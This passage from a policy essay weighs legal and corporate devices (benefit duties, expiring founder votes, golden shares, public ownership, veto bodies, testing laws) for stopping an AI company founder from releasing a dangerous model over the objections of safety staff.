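In the example, an attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order against the release, but someone would first have to report the safety staff's objection quickly. The founder's lawyers would then argue that an early release also benefits the public, and a judge would find it hard to disagree if the law only required directors to balance competing interests. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. For instance, the law could forbid a company to release a model over its safety staff's written objection until an outside expert had reviewed the evidence.

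The founder might also escape the duty altogether by having the company give up its benefit status, as xAI did in Nevada in 2024. A Delaware company can do the same if holders of a majority of the votes agree. California's agreement with OpenAI rests on the state's authority over charities, so a legislature would have to impose the duty on every large developer, whatever its legal form.

In the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, reproduced by LexBlog, Goldblatt argues that even a stricter law would not address steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal decision, or government demands too strong for any company to resist. Goldblatt still sees some value in corporate structure, because it can make a failure visible and costly and so prompt a response from outside. That response would help more with later releases than with the one where the failure occurred.

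### Expiry dates and equal votes on safety

Law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that founder control becomes harder to justify with time. In 2017 they proposed that a founder's extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them. Companies outside AI have already adopted similar limits. Groupon, an online discount company, merged its two classes of voting stock in 2016, five years after going public, as its charter required.

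Meta went public in 2012, so a ten-year limit would have ended Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2022 unless the other shareholders had extended them. Without them, his share of the votes would fall from 60.8% to about 13.5%, based on April 2026 figures. SpaceX went public in 2026, so Elon Musk would keep his extra votes until 2036 under the same rule. If Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk of losing control of AI within three years is even roughly right, a 2036 expiry could come too late.

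A founder would also have to accept the expiry date, and Zuckerberg has used his votes to defeat a proposal for equal voting rights. A legislature or a stock exchange could impose the rule on new listings, but applying it to existing companies would take away founders' existing rights and would probably lead to lawsuits.

If the extra votes had expired before the dispute in the example, the directors could forbid the release without expecting the founder to replace them. The founder would appeal to the other shareholders, who might well support the release because a rival was two weeks from launch.

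Supporters of equal votes can reply that large index funds own shares in most of the economy, so a serious cyberattack could cost them more than three months of one company's sales. That gives the funds a reason to be careful, but AI proposals at Meta have not yet won majorities.

A narrower proposal would keep the founder's extra votes for ordinary business but give every share one vote on safety matters. The company would have to define safety matters in advance, because otherwise the founder would call a release an ordinary product decision. It would also need weeks to organise a vote, and would have to explain the danger to thousands of shareholders without teaching attackers how to exploit it.

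It would be more practical to give shareholders other than the founder the sole power to elect and remove two or three safety directors, and require those directors' consent for a risky release. The directors could examine the evidence in private and decide within days.

### Golden shares and public stakes

A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, no matter how much of the company they own. The US government obtained its first in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the government can appoint one independent director and veto several kinds of decision, including moving jobs abroad and closing or idling plants. The share has no expiry date.

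The government used its golden share in US Steel within months. In September 2025 the company announced it would close a steelworks with about 800 employees in Granite City, Illinois. President Trump vetoed the closure (Paoli, 2025), and US Steel had complied by the time the *Harvard Law Review* published its account. This is strong evidence that a golden share can change a company's plans quickly.

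But the government used that veto to prevent a shutdown. If an AI company's golden share also covered "closure or idling", officials could stop the company from withdrawing a dangerous model that the armed forces relied on. A golden share designed for safety would have to give the government a veto over releases but leave the company free to withdraw its models.

The US government also had unusual leverage over US Steel, because federal law lets it attach conditions to foreign takeovers that threaten national security. It can't use that power over an American-owned developer unless a foreign buyer appears. Otherwise, the company would have to consent to any conditions, or Congress would have to pass a law.

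In the example, officials holding a suitable golden share could veto the release on the day they learned of the danger. The founder would respond by lobbying the president. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that this kind of politics is unavoidable when a government is both regulator and shareholder. It cites the French carmaker Renault. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%. This allowed it to block a resolution for equal voting and keep the double votes that the law gave long-term shareholders, including itself. R Street fears that officials with a stake in an AI company would also influence what its models tell people.

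Defenders can answer some of these objections. The *Harvard Law Review* account points out that a company must agree to a golden share, and that it can try to persuade officials case by case under a veto but not under a fixed rule. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Neither reply removes the danger of a president using a safety veto to reward a friendly founder or punish a hostile one.

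R Street reports that OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5% of its stock, which OpenAI presents as a way to share the financial gains of AI with the public. Without special rights, the stake would not let the government block any company decision. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation would still appoint the directors. If Meta issued the government 5% of its stock as ordinary one-vote shares, the government would have about 2.3% of the votes and Zuckerberg would still have about 59%.

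The stake could make officials less willing to order a delay, because a long pause would reduce its value. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth about $43 billion.

**The Sanders bill.** In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to make the public half-owner of the largest AI companies. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes a seven-member commission that would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also appoint people to the companies'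 boards, according to *An End to AI Competition*, a critical account from the American Action Forum.

The commission's power would depend on the votes attached to its stock. If Meta issued enough new one-vote shares for the public to own half of the company, Zuckerberg would have about 42% of the votes, the commission 31% and everyone else 27%. The commission would need most of the other shareholders' votes to outvote him. If the commission instead took half of every existing holding, including Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares, it would have half of the votes and could block anything that needed a majority.

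A commission with that much power could require its directors' consent before a release. But it would also have to consider jobs, competition, the environment and the companies' finances. The fund would pay Americans a dividend, which Sanders puts at about $1,000 a year to start, and voters who came to expect that money might dislike a long pause as much as other shareholders would.

According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Trump has shown interest in public stakes, but his former AI adviser, David Sacks, opposes the bill (Fortune, 2026).

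### A founder's protection from investors can protect the founder from everyone

Hart and Zingales, the economists who proposed the idea of "amoral drift", listed dual-class shares as one way a well-meaning founder could stop investors from making a company abandon its principles. These shares would also let a reckless founder ignore other shareholders' objections.

If the founder instead wants to wait three months and investors want to launch, the founder's extra votes protect the delay, and an expiry date on those votes would remove that protection. The table gives a rough judgment of each device, assuming its legal protections hold.

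| Proposal | Protection from a reckless founder | Protection from impatient investors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee required by law | Weak | Weak |
| Protected veto body | Strong | Strong |
| Company limited by guarantee | Strong | Strong, though lenders may gain influence |
| Enforceable public benefit duties | Moderate | Moderate |
| Founder's extra votes expire | Strong after the expiry date | Reduced if the founder is cautious |
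| Equal votes on safety matters | Moderate | Reduced if the founder is cautious |
| Golden share | Depends on the government | Depends on the government |
| Half-ownership by the public | Depends on the commission and its votes | Depends on the commission and its votes |

A veto body does well on both counts because it takes one decision away from whoever controls the company and leaves them the rest. It should be able to block a release but not order one, so the founder could still choose to wait. If a company plans to let its founder's extra votes expire, it should set up the veto body first. Otherwise the investors would take control on the expiry date with no veto body to restrain them, and they might refuse to create one.

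Guarding against both groups is hard. Even Anthropic's trust is better protected from outside investors than from the founders and employees.

### If the rival launches anyway

None of these devices would stop the rival in the example. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because "unguarded" firms would rush to take the business guarded ones gave up. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also warns that competitors can undercut a company that spends money on safety, so voluntary commitments tend to weaken.

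The force of the objection depends on how much harm the rival's model would do in place of the one that waits. Let *H* be the harm that the founder's model would cause during the three months, and let *r* be the fraction of it that would happen anyway because attackers used the rival's model instead. The delay then prevents

(1 − *r*)*H*.

If *r* is 0.8, waiting prevents only a fifth of the harm. But *r* could be much lower if the rival's model is worse at hacking or has better safeguards, and the founder has an obvious reason to overestimate *r*. Both companies can also use this argument to excuse launching, each treating the other's launch as inevitable.

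A three-month hold may also harm the company less than the founder fears. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a leading model for some weeks in 2026, and neither appears to have lost its place among the leaders. A year's delay would do more harm, as would a short one at a weaker company that was about to run out of money.

If the two companies agreed to wait, *r* would fall towards zero and neither would lose customers to the other. But competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, and each might suspect the other of preparing to launch. A government request can help with both problems, and one reportedly led three American developers to pause their research into breaking encryption.

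If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimate, a Chinese developer could release a comparable model by the time the American companies were ready to release theirs. But the American companies could keep improving their next models during the hold, so they would not have to give up their whole lead.

A legal requirement would apply even to companies that refuse to cooperate. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* acknowledged that society needs more than "voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of that document, objects that OpenAI specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure the risks or who would assess them. Eight days after OpenAI published its document,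 Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on American aviation regulation.

Under a testing law of this kind, a regulator could hold back both models until they passed the same test. The founder's 60% and the rival's launch date would no longer matter. The founder could still lobby to weaken the test, challenge it in court or launch first in another country.

Congress or a state could also rely on private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a public commission license private bodies to set and enforce safety standards. Developers that joined one would gain protection from certain lawsuits. If the commission found a body negligent, it could revoke the licence, and every developer in that body would lose the protection. The other members would therefore have a reason to object if the body approved the founder's model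 too easily. The founder could leave the scheme, but would then lose the protection too.

Any regulator would still depend on what the company told it. If the founder could dismiss the safety staff before they reported their findings, the regulator might not know there was anything to test for. A protected safety body inside the company would be useful even if the regulator had the legal power to order a stop, provided the body could send its evidence to the regulator without the founder's permission.
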